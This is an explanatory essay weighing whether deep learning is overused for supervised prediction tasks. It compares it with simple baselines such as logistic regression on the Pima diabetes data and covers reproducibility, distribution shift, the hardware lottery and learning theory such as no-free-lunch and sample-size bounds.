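# Deep learning as the default for supervised problems, and what it means for reliability

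## What is being claimed about deep learning and prediction

In supervised learning, a program learns to predict an output from an input by fitting a function to examples whose correct outputs are already known. Credit scoring, reading medical scans and forecasting demand are all supervised problems. Deep learning is one family of methods for solving them. It uses neural networks with many layers, and training adjusts their parameters step by step to reduce prediction error. Neural networks are decades old, but deep ones became the best-known technique in artificial intelligence only after 2012, when one beat previous results on ImageNet, an image-recognition challenge. In November 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, told MIT Technology Review that deep learning was "going to be able to do everything". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized that remark in *Deep Learning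 Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus.

Few people now dispute deep learning's record on images, speech or language. The dispute is about more ordinary prediction problems, such as making predictions from a table of patient records or a bank's loan data. Critics hold that researchers use deep networks on these problems out of habit, that this has led journals to publish many claimed gains that don't hold up when checked, and that the resulting systems fail more easily than simpler ones would.

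### One small prediction problem

A widely used data set records eight measurements for each of 768 Pima women in Arizona, including blood glucose, body mass index and age, and whether she developed diabetes within five years. The measurements are the input and the diagnosis is the known answer, or label. Predicting the diagnosis is classification, because the label falls into one of two categories. Predicting a continuous quantity, such as next year's glucose reading, would be regression. Supervised learning covers both, and *Rethinking supervised learning* (Hernandez-Garcia, 2020) points out that the labels need not come from human annotators. This breadth has let engineers rework tasks as different as writing text and playing chess so that each contains a supervised problem.

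Fitting the function requires a loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the known answers. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the model put a woman's chance of diabetes at 69%, the loss is 0.37 if she developed the disease and 1.17 if she did not. Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss over the examples.

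A sufficiently flexible function can match its training examples exactly, including chance patterns, and still predict badly for anyone else. Researchers therefore hold some records back. They might fit the model to 512 of the women, chosen at random, and measure its accuracy on the other 256. That accuracy, the test score, estimates only how well the model would do on more women from the same place and period. At another hospital, or after a change in how laboratories measure glucose, the data may differ from the training data, which is called distribution shift. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) stress in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that a random split cannot show whether a model will still predict well after such a shift, because both parts of the split come from the same source.

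### Four ways to make the same prediction

One woman has a glucose reading of 160 and a body mass index of 34. The crudest way to predict whether she will develop diabetes ignores both numbers. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, define a trivial predictor as one that returns a constant or applies a fixed rule with no fitted parameters. Here it would predict "no diabetes" for everyone and be wrong 35% of the time, because 35% of the women developed the disease.

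Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a fitted weight, adds the results into a score $s$, and converts the score to a probability with $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. With invented but plausible weights, and only two measurements to keep the sum short,

$$s = -9 + 0.04 \times 160 + 0.1 \times 34 = 0.8,$$

which gives a probability of 0.69. Ten more points of glucose always add 0.4 to the score, whether the woman is heavy or thin. That rigidity makes the method cheap and easy to understand, and it makes logistic regression a typical simple baseline, meaning a plain method that researchers run for comparison.

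Gradient-boosted trees drop the restriction. A small decision tree sorts the women into groups, for instance by whether glucose exceeds 127 and then by whether body mass index exceeds 30, and assigns a number to each group. The program then fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on for perhaps several hundred trees. The woman's score is the sum of the numbers from every group she falls into, so high glucose can count for more in a heavy patient than in a thin one. The resulting model is complex, but the method is still conventional because it is well established and is not deep learning.

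In a deep network, the measurements feed a layer of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum, much as logistic regression does, and then applies a simple nonlinear step such as replacing negative values with zero. Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, and a last unit turns the final sum into a probability. Without the layers in between, the network would be exactly logistic regression. Training uses backpropagation to calculate how the loss would change with each weight, and gradient descent to move all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent is not unique to deep learning, since linear regression can use it too, as Rothschild (2026) observes in *The New Associationism*. Deep learning is distinctive for the range of functions that many layers can represent.

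How much that extra range improves accuracy depends on the data. David Hand's *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) compared three error rates on the Pima records: 35.0% for the trivial rule, 22.1% for linear discriminant analysis (a 1930s method closely related to logistic regression) and 19.8% for the best method he could find in the literature. The linear method achieved 85% of the best method's improvement over the trivial rule. The remaining gap amounts to about six women in a test set of 256, a difference that the random split could easily produce by chance. Across ten randomly selected data sets, the linear method's share of the improvement was never lower than 85%, and it exceeded 90% on seven. Hand also records an objection to this measure. On one of the ten, a set of image segments, the linear method achieved 91% of the possible improvement but still made nearly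 six times as many errors as the best method (8.3% against 1.4%), which is a large difference for anyone affected by the errors.

### The four-step argument

The critics' case runs as a chain:

1. People try deep learning first.
2. So they skip simple comparisons, or weaken them.
3. So the gains they publish are overstated and fail to reproduce.
4. So the systems they build are more fragile than simpler ones would be.

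The first step in the argument is that researchers habitually try deep learning first. The best evidence for this would be a record of what research teams tried and in what order, but most of the existing evidence is more indirect. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2025), software engineering researchers conjecture that the habit reflects a general cognitive bias. In experiments, people asked to improve a logo or a LEGO tower systematically overlooked the option of removing something. The researchers also cite cases from their own field, including one in which older text-mining methods predicted the effort in software projects better than a deep learning system and ran over 100 times faster. The cases are solid enough, but it is a guess that the bias seen in the experiments also explains research practice. Evidence against the claim would be teams that fitted a simple model, found it inadequate and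 only then moved on to deep learning. Trying deep learning first is also not a mistake where it really is the best tool.

It is easier to check whether comparisons are missing or weak, because anyone can read the papers. Ellington and colleagues say a new deep learning method needs tests that remove its components one at a time, a comparison with simpler kinds of model, and a comparison with the best existing models of similar complexity. Even when a paper includes the simpler model, the comparison can be worthless. Every method has settings that its user must choose, and the baseline is often weak when researchers search hard for good settings for their own network and leave the simpler model on its defaults. *Ten Quick Tips for Deep Learning in Biology* (2021) advises biologists to tune several traditional models fully before starting on a deep one, because comparing unequally tuned models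 can lead to false conclusions. Weak comparisons can arise without bad faith, since Hand notes that people get the best out of the methods they know, and that inventors run many of the comparisons involving their own methods. Equal tuning on both sides, reported openly, would count against this step.

A gain reported without a strong baseline may still be real. Checking it means adding that baseline or trying to reproduce the original result. An early example of such a check is *Strong Baselines for Simple Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2017), on systems that answer factual questions from a structured database. The researchers concluded that deep learning had certainly advanced the state of the art but that the improvements were "far more modest than the literature suggests". Leakage, where a model trains on information that would not be available at prediction time, can also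 inflate a gain. A gain that holds up after these problems are ruled out would refute this step of the argument, and such gains exist. On the benchmark *TabArena* (2025), well-tuned neural networks perform as well as boosted trees or slightly better, and both far outperform linear models.

The last step compares how models behave once conditions change. A simple model might fail as badly as a deep network under distribution shift, so both need to be tested on the same change. Hand ran such a test, with a decision tree as the complex model, on records of 24-month personal loans from a British bank. He built a linear rule and a tree from every other customer among the first 5,000, then applied both to later customers up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at the start, but its lead had begun to fade by around the 40,000th customer. The bank must wait two years to learn which loans went bad,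 so by the time it could have built the tree and put it to use, it would already have reached the 40,000th customer. The test used one data set and no deep network, and Hand describes a shrinking advantage, so it supports the claim that complex models are no better in practice more firmly than the claim that they are more fragile.

Lin and colleagues give a condition under which a linear model predicts better than a flexible one. Suppose the true relationship has a straight-line part that stays the same everywhere and a curved part that a flexible model learns at one hospital. At a second hospital, the curved part has the same shape but only a fraction $a$ of its strength. The flexible model is now off by $1-a$ times the curve, and the linear model, which left the curve out, is off by $a$ times the curve. So the linear model has the smaller error only when $a$ is below one half. The linear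 model has no protection if the straight-line part changes, and Lin and colleagues say that linearity alone does not make a model robust.

### Fragile claims and fragile models

The inference from step 3 to step 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because step 3 is about claims in papers and step 4 is about models. A fragile claim is a published result that fails when somebody checks it, while a fragile model is one that fails when conditions change, and either can occur without the other.

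A paper might report that a deep network predicts loan defaults five points better than logistic regression, only for a second team to close the gap by tuning the logistic regression properly. The claim that the network is more accurate would then be wrong, but the network may still predict defaults as well as the logistic regression for years. Ellington and colleagues matched or beat the published deep learning score with automatically built baselines on 12 of 36 scientific tasks. Their result helps show how much the networks had added, but not how any of them would perform under new conditions.

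The reverse case, in which a model's test score is genuine but the model fails on altered inputs, is at least as important. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on models that answer questions about a passage of text. When Jia and Liang inserted an irrelevant but similar-sounding sentence into the passages, mean accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. A reviewer who checked the baselines and reran the code would have found nothing wrong with the original scores. Training can even produce several models that have equal test scores but behave differently on other data, a problem called underspecification.

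### Older forms of the complaint

Versions of this argument predate deep learning. *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) tested rules that use a single attribute. On 16 standard data sets they were 5.7 percentage points less accurate on average than C4, a leading decision-tree program, and on 14 of the 16 the average gap was only 3.1. The gaps were much larger on the other two, chess endgames (67.6% against 99.2% for C4) and soybean diseases (81.0% against 97.5%). In *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006), Holte concluded that researchers should start with the simplest rule and move on only if it proves unacceptable, because nobody can tell in advance how much of a problem such a rule will capture. On the Pima records, one attribute raised accuracy from 65.1% to 73.6%, and a second level of the tree added barely a point. On four of Holte's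 other data sets, though, the second level helped more than the first.

Hand's broader "illusion of progress" argument was that small laboratory gains from sophisticated classifiers disappear when populations change, labels are uncertain and the costs of error are unknown. The statistician Jerome Friedman (2006) replied in *Comment* that new methods can be hyped and still bring important progress. Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances but doubted how large they were in practice.

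The best-known early critique of deep learning itself is by Marcus, who listed ten limits, including its need for large amounts of data, opacity, trouble with open-ended inference and dependence on a stable world, and urged people to treat it as one tool among many. Several of these limits no longer hold. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had even tried to use deep learning on commonsense questions such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son. Chatbots now answer such questions routinely. Rothschild judges the old objection that networks cannot manage structured thinking or learn from a single example "no longer plausible". Marcus has since conceded that he did not anticipate how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work, but he stands by most of the rest of his critique. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus,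 2026), he still argues that scaling is not enough.

For prediction, the most important limit Marcus describes is that deep learning does well when the test data closely resemble the training data and less well when they do not. He also notes that all statistical techniques, which include logistic regression, suffer when their assumptions fail. We therefore cannot tell from his warning whether a deep network is more fragile than logistic regression.

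## How deep learning spread from images to almost every prediction task

The critics first claim that people try deep learning before anything else. If they do, it is partly because of a handful of large wins between 2012 and 2020 on problems that specialists had worked on for decades.

The best known came in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network that left the right category out of its five best guesses on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a version with 60 million parameters that learned from 1.3 million labeled photographs and ran on graphics chips, or GPUs.

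Speech recognition changed at about the same time. The standard systems used one component to model how sounds follow each other and another to judge which sound each instant of audio matched. Several research groups replaced the second component with a deep network. On Switchboard, a benchmark of recorded telephone conversations, this cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. The older approach needed several systems working together and nearly seven times as much training speech to match that result.

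In 2016 Google reported that its new neural translation system made 60% fewer errors on average than the phrase-based system it was replacing, when human raters compared the two on simple, isolated sentences. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a blind contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Its median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. Rival teams were also using neural networks by then, so the gap reflects AlphaFold's quality more than the general benefit of deep learning.

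These results came against strong baselines. Rival teams entered and tuned their own systems in ImageNet and CASP, and the speech and translation networks had to beat mature systems. But all four problems use raw inputs (pixels, sound, text, chains of amino acids) in which a single value means very little by itself. A glucose reading in a patient's record is already meaningful, so a network has less to discover in that kind of data.

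### Turning other tasks into supervised ones

Classifying labeled photographs is an obvious supervised problem, but writing an essay or playing chess is not, because nobody can supply the one correct essay or game. Rothschild argues that deep learning reached such tasks through reformulation, which means rewriting a task so that it contains a supervised problem. In his view, popular accounts give too much credit to faster chips and larger data sets, which would have achieved little without this conceptual work. He presents three main cases, ordered by how far the supervised problem is from the original task.

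Language needs the smallest change. A model trains on ordinary text by predicting each word from the words before it. Given "the patient's blood sugar was", the label is whatever word came next in the original, perhaps "high". The loss is the same negative logarithm as in the diabetes example, averaged over all $T$ words of the text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

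A 500-word page yields about 500 labeled examples without anyone having to label them. People were surprised that models trained this way can translate, summarize and hold a conversation.

Diffusion models generate images using a network trained on a regression problem. Engineers add random noise to a photograph and train the network to predict that noise from the noisy picture. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.60 and the noise adds 0.25, the network receives 0.85 and should output 0.25, which it can estimate only from the rest of the picture. Because the engineers record the noise they add, they have millions of labels without anyone labeling pictures by hand. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts some of the noise that the network predicts.

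Rothschild finds game playing the most striking case. Chess provides one piece of feedback, a win or a loss, after dozens of moves, with no indication of which moves were good. Temporal difference learning gets around this by training a network to estimate a value $V(s)$, roughly the chance of winning from position $s$, and by using the network's own later estimate as the label for the earlier one:

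$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)].$$

If the network rates a position at 0.50 and the next one at 0.60, then with $\alpha = 0.1$ the first rating rises to 0.51. At the end of the game the real result replaces the estimate, and over many games these results change the ratings of earlier positions too. The program can then choose moves that lead to highly rated positions. Gerald Tesauro built a backgammon program along these lines in the early 1990s, and DeepMind later trained networks to predict value in video games, chess and Go. Its best-known chess and Go programs used the final result of each game as the label.

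Rothschild points out that anyone can cast almost any learning problem as a supervised one in principle. His finding is that so many of these problems have a supervised form that networks can solve in practice, though some do not. For example, he notes that even with extensive data, deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of bodies that obey them. Such a network might still predict the motion of bodies like those in its training data, but without the law there is less reason to trust its predictions for very different ones.

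Reformulation is also easy to confuse with something much less impressive. A table of patient records needs no rewriting, since it was a supervised problem from the start. Recasting means treating such a problem as one for deep learning by default, before anyone has properly tried the simpler methods. The success of reformulation is weak evidence in favor of recasting. Next-word prediction draws on a practically unlimited supply of labels, while the Pima data set has 768, and its eight columns offer no obvious way to make more. (Developers of foundation models for tables try to get around this by pre-training on large numbers of other tables.)

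### One toolkit for every kind of data

Reformulation does make deep learning convenient. The same training procedure now works for vision, language and games. Rothschild contrasts this with methods that need a new set of hypotheses for each domain. The speech researchers saw this early, when they applied their training recipe for voice search unaltered to Switchboard and got the large improvement described above. They also found that some hand-designed adjustments, such as correcting for the length of a speaker's vocal tract, helped deep networks less than shallow ones, probably because the deep networks' lower layers were already learning something similar.

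A team that knows these tools can often move to a new kind of data by changing the input layer, the output layer and the loss. The same approach has since produced AI weather models and foundation models for time series.

It is well established that the deep learning toolkit is general, but much harder to know how often convenience decides which method a team tries first. The convenience argument is weakest for tables, because logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees take a few lines of code, run on a laptop and already suit data in rows and columns. A team that uses a deep network on a table probably expects better predictions or already has the network running for something else.

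### The bet on computing power

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is a well-known defense of the expectation of better predictions. In it, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have done far better than methods that build in human knowledge. He explains that adding expert knowledge is the obvious way to improve over the few years of a typical project, when computing power seems fixed, but that over a slightly longer period computing gets much cheaper and general methods overtake.

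He gives four cases. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract, and deep learning later improved on those methods while using even less of that knowledge. In vision, researchers had designed programs to look for edges and other features. Modern networks build in little beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and a few similar assumptions.

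Sutton's lesson doesn't fully justify trying a deep network before logistic regression. He contrasts general methods with hand-built knowledge, and logistic regression and boosted trees are also general methods, with no theory of diabetes built in. In his speech example, the statistical approach that won in the 1970s later became the conventional method that deep networks beat around 2012. The lesson therefore favors a deep network over boosted trees only where the network makes better use of extra computing power. That usually also requires a lot of data, and a bank with 5,000 past loans can't get more of them by buying faster chips.

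Sutton calls his cases some of the most prominent examples, which is fair for an essay, but nobody can get a success rate from cases chosen that way. Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* cites a review of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, that found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. Vision is one of the four fields he drew on, so this is good evidence that the pattern held there but very little evidence about loans or hospital records. The economist Brad DeLong raised the same problem when he reprinted the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025). He accepted that the bet on scale keeps winning and asked how far the set of problems on which it wins extends.

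### The hardware lottery

Sutton treats cheaper computing as helping any method that can use it. Sara Hooker, then at Google, pointed out that chips favor some methods over others. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she coined the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep learning, which first lost the lottery and then won it. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation and convolutional networks, but the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Hooker attributes much of the delay to the processors of the time. Each layer of a network computes many weighted sums, which amounts to multiplying matrices. An ordinary processor (a CPU) is good at long sequences of varied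 instructions, but it is slow at multiplying large matrices because it can't fetch the data from memory fast enough. GPUs, designed for graphics, happened to be very good at doing many simple calculations in parallel. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules but make neural networks cumbersome to write. Hooker suspects that rule-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because of these tools.

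Hardware now favors deep learning, and this advantage may reinforce itself. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have many users. Her example of a method that loses out is the capsule network, which is meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on the specialized chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about generative AI, where chips tuned for transformers, the design behind most language models, could discourage work on alternatives such as text diffusion.

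Hooker concedes that the claim is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. The delay in deep learning is still persuasive evidence, since the results improved once the hardware arrived, though the algorithms had hardly changed. The lottery explains less about small prediction problems, because logistic regression needs no special chip. But it can explain why so much of the field's attention, money and teaching has gone to deep networks, and that may be enough to make them the first thing a newcomer thinks of.

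### What adopting AI does for a scientist's career

If using AI helps scientists get published and cited, some will use it whether or not the problem requires it. The largest study of this question is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues (preprint 2024, *Nature* 2026). They analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop the methods themselves. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. Twelve experts labeled a sample without seeing the model's answers, and the model scored 0.875 against their labels on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms (1 is perfect).

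The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Since 1980 the share has grown about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology, and the growth sped up when deep learning arrived. Hao and colleagues date the deep learning era from 2015, the year of an image-recognition network called ResNet, and the generative era from 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. AI of any kind is still far from a default across the natural sciences, though most papers in these fields involve no prediction problem.

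Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an expected 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for the others. Leading a project here means appearing as last author, the usual place for the head of a team. Hao and colleagues suggest that these benefits may be driving adoption.

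They also warn that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between using AI and having more impact. The productivity gap persisted when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which they take as a sign that AI contributes to it. But scientists who take up AI may differ in ambition, funding or skill in ways that don't show in their early publications. The career analysis also counts anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI user, so scientists who publish more have more chances to qualify. If the productivity comparison uses the same rule, it would show some gap even if AI had no effect.

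The study's broad definition of AI is a bigger difficulty for the question of deep learning. Its most common methods include convolutional networks, but also support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are much older than the deep learning boom. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis are in the top 15. A doctor who predicted diabetes with the same linear method that Hand used on the Pima records could therefore count as an AI adopter. AI papers also attracted extra citations in every era, including the one before 2015. This reward seems to apply to machine learning in general, which gives a scientist a reason to use some fashionable method but no special reason to prefer a deep network to a random forest.

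Hao and colleagues found that, across science as a whole, AI papers covered a range of topics 4.63% narrower than other papers, and later papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with each other. The AI work clustered in areas with plentiful data. AlphaFold, however, seems to have broadened research in its own field. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. They have so far found no matching rise in early-stage drug development.

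A second large study, Ding, Lawson and Shapira's *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), is more favorable to AI. It compared 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that did not, controlling for field, year, team size and other differences. The AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field for novelty, which the researchers measured by how unusual a mix of journals each paper cited. They were also 8.9 points more likely to be among the most cited tenth after three years, and 9.6 points more likely after ten.

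The novelty result is weaker than it looks. A biologist who applies a computer vision model to cells has to cite both biology and computer vision, so the reference list will be unusual whatever the paper found. Ding and colleagues concede that the effect may be "perhaps even largely" mechanical for work that applies an existing model to a new subject. That kind of work, which is also the closest to the habit critics complain about, had the largest advantage in unusual references (19.1 points) and the smallest in introducing new terms that other papers went on to use (2.3 points). The citation advantage may partly reflect what reviewers and editors like, since the study includes only peer-reviewed papers.

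Publication counts like these can show how quickly a method spreads and how well its users do, but not whether a problem needed the method. Titles, abstracts and citations don't show whether something simpler would have predicted as well, or what a team tried first. A well-cited deep learning paper would look the same in both studies whether its team had compared the method with six carefully tuned alternatives or with none.

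### Overlooking the simpler option

More direct evidence comes from a survey cited in *How Low Can You Go?*, which found that only 5% of 229 software engineering papers on large language models compared the model with a simpler approach. The survey covers one field and one kind of model. The share is still very low, even if some of the other papers dealt with tasks, such as writing code from a description, for which no simple method was a serious candidate.

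Kishan Ganguly and Tim Menzies, who cite the survey, blame the bias against removing things. The evidence for this bias is reasonably solid. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams et al., 2021) reports that, across eight experiments, participants were less likely to spot a useful removal when nothing in the task prompted them to consider one, when they had only one attempt, or when they had to keep other things in mind. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists one successful replication, in which participants produced 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for removing something.

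The experiments studied people who already had a design in front of them, so they apply best to cases like a researcher who adds a layer to a working network and never checks whether it would do as well with fewer layers. A researcher choosing a method for a new data set has nothing to subtract from yet, so that choice seems more likely to come from fashion, the researcher's training and the expectation of better accuracy.

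The experiments suggest a way to check this. Participants found the subtractive option more often when the task included a reminder that it was available. A journal's requirement to report a simple baseline is much the same reminder. If the bias is an important cause, we should see authors in such journals start to choose simpler models more often, rather than only report the baseline.

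## What theory says about choosing between deep and simple models

Researchers sometimes justify neural networks with a mathematical result that is little help in deciding which method to try. Cheng, Petrides and Li (2025) write in *Estimating the Minimum Sample Size for Neural Network Model Fitting* that large enough networks can approximate any complex relationship, and that this underpins their success with language and images. Mathematicians proved such an approximation result around 1990.

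### What a network can represent

The universal approximation theorem concerns networks with a single layer of units between input and output. Scale every input to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\sigma$ be an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Each unit applies $\sigma$ to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the results:

$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

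Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that for any continuous function $f$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, some network of this form satisfies $|G(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$ for every input. If a woman's chance of diabetes varies continuously with her eight measurements, some network matches it to within one percentage point everywhere. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that $\sigma$ can be any continuous, bounded, nonconstant function, not just an S-shaped one. The common function that replaces negative values with zero is unbounded, but subtracting one such unit from another can give a bounded ramp, so Hornik's result also covers networks that use it.

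Cybenko puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. His proof works by contradiction, so it shows that a suitable network exists without giving a way to find it. The theorem also doesn't involve data. It gives no reason to prefer deep networks, because one hidden layer is enough and other methods have the same property. Cybenko compares his sums to Fourier series, which add up waves.

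The amount of data needed is a serious obstacle. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) shows that if all we know about a function of $d$ inputs is that networks can approximate it well, any method that learns from examples needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ of them to guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ everywhere. With eight inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, that is on the order of 100 million examples, even if the examples contain no noise and a small network could fit the function almost perfectly. By contrast, if polynomials can approximate a class of functions at a certain rate, some method can achieve that rate from examples.

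Guaranteeing a small average error takes far fewer examples, because the error can shrink at nearly $1/\sqrt{m}$ with $m$ examples, however many input variables there are. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) proved in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* that no method can guarantee a much faster rate when there are many input variables, so halving the root-mean-square error takes roughly four times as many examples.

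Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that deep learning is unsuitable for problems that require high accuracy everywhere, but their bounds apply to every method that learns from examples, so they don't favor logistic regression or boosted trees. A classical method can beat the bounds only when the analyst knows something more about the function, such as that it is very smooth. The bounds also describe the worst function in a huge class, and real problems may be far easier.

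### Why no method wins everywhere

A method's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that let it generalize beyond its training examples. Logistic regression assumes that ten more points of glucose add the same amount to every woman's score. A convolutional network assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one corner of a picture is worth detecting anywhere else in it.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses a simple example to show why every method needs an inductive bias. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and each time predicts whether it will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls were. There are eight possible histories. The rule "always predict tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. The counts are the same for all 128 possible rules, including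 perverse ones that predict the opposite of the last bowl. If the eight histories are equally likely, every rule is therefore wrong half the time on average.

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) presents the general result, the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely speaking, for any two methods A and B, there are as many problems where A makes fewer errors on unseen cases as problems where B does. This holds even if A is cross-validation, which picks the candidate that best predicts held-back data, and B picks the candidate that predicts it worst. The theorem covers error measures like the share of wrong answers. For squared error, Wolpert (1995) found that some methods do have an advantage whatever the problem.

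Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that treating all histories as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because two tasty breakfasts would then be no evidence about the third. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that real data look nothing like what this assumption implies. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. If labels were coin flips, the chance that any program could compress them by 20 bits or more would be at most about one in 500,000. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of most of the real data sets they tried. They also rearranged tables, such as records of airline delays, into tiny pictures and gave them to a network designed for photographs. The network still predicted well. They attribute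 this almost entirely to a general tendency of networks to fit simple functions.

Wolpert never claimed that all real problems are equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he calls the uniform distribution over problems a tool, and points out that showing the real distribution to be uneven does not tell anyone which algorithm to use. He makes that point about search algorithms, but he also says that a prediction method's success depends on how well it is aligned with the real problem. Goldblum and colleagues show that a network's inductive bias suits more kinds of data than its designers intended, but not that it suits tabular data better than the bias of boosted trees, which handle sudden jumps and irrelevant columns well.

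### What an extra parameter costs

In ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, we can calculate the price of flexibility exactly. Suppose each outcome is a true value plus random noise with variance $s$, and we fit $p$ parameters to $n$ examples. The fit cannot tell noise from signal, so it absorbs the part of the noise that happens to look like a combination of the $p$ inputs. On average that part has a total squared size of $s\,p$. Spread over $n$ examples, it adds

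$$\text{extra error} = \frac{s\,p}{n}$$

to the mean squared error of the predictions. (The formula assumes that we predict new outcomes for the same inputs, which statisticians call a fixed design.)

Suppose $s=1$ and we measure error beyond the unpredictable noise. A model with 10 parameters that misses a curved part of the truth, adding 0.05 to its squared error, has an error of $0.05+10/n$. A model with 1,000 parameters that can represent the truth perfectly has an error of $1000/n$.

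| Examples | 10 parameters, misses the curve | 1,000 parameters, correct form |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.055 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.100 |
| 19,800 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 |
| 100,000 | 0.0501 | 0.010 |

The simpler model, though wrong, predicts better until the sample size $n$ reaches 19,800. In general, if the larger model has $k$ more parameters and fitting the curve reduces mean squared error by $b$, the two models break even at $n = s\,k/b$, where $s$ is the noise variance. The break-even point therefore doubles if $s$ doubles or $b$ halves.

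The same formula can favor a modest increase in complexity. A linear model that predicts next year's glucose from eight measurements has nine parameters, including a constant. Adding every square and every product of two measurements brings the total to 45. If the noise and the curvature missed by the linear model stay the same, the larger model would start to predict better at 720 examples. The Pima data set, with 768 women, would be just big enough, but holding back 256 of them for testing would leave only 512.

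### Why deep networks need not pay this price

By this reasoning, the ImageNet network of 2012 should have failed, because it had about 46 parameters for every training photograph. But when least squares has more parameters than examples, infinitely many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, and the predictions depend on which one the training procedure returns.

A penalty on large weights is one way to steer the choice. It reduces the cost of noise from $p$ parameters to, at most, an effective number,

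$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the data reveal about one combination of weights. Suppose that, with $\alpha=1$, ten combinations have $\lambda=100$ and 990 have $\lambda=0.01$. The 1,000-parameter model then pays for at most about 20 parameters. In return, the penalty shrinks any real effect that lies in the other 990 directions, so the bargain is good only if most of the truth lies elsewhere.

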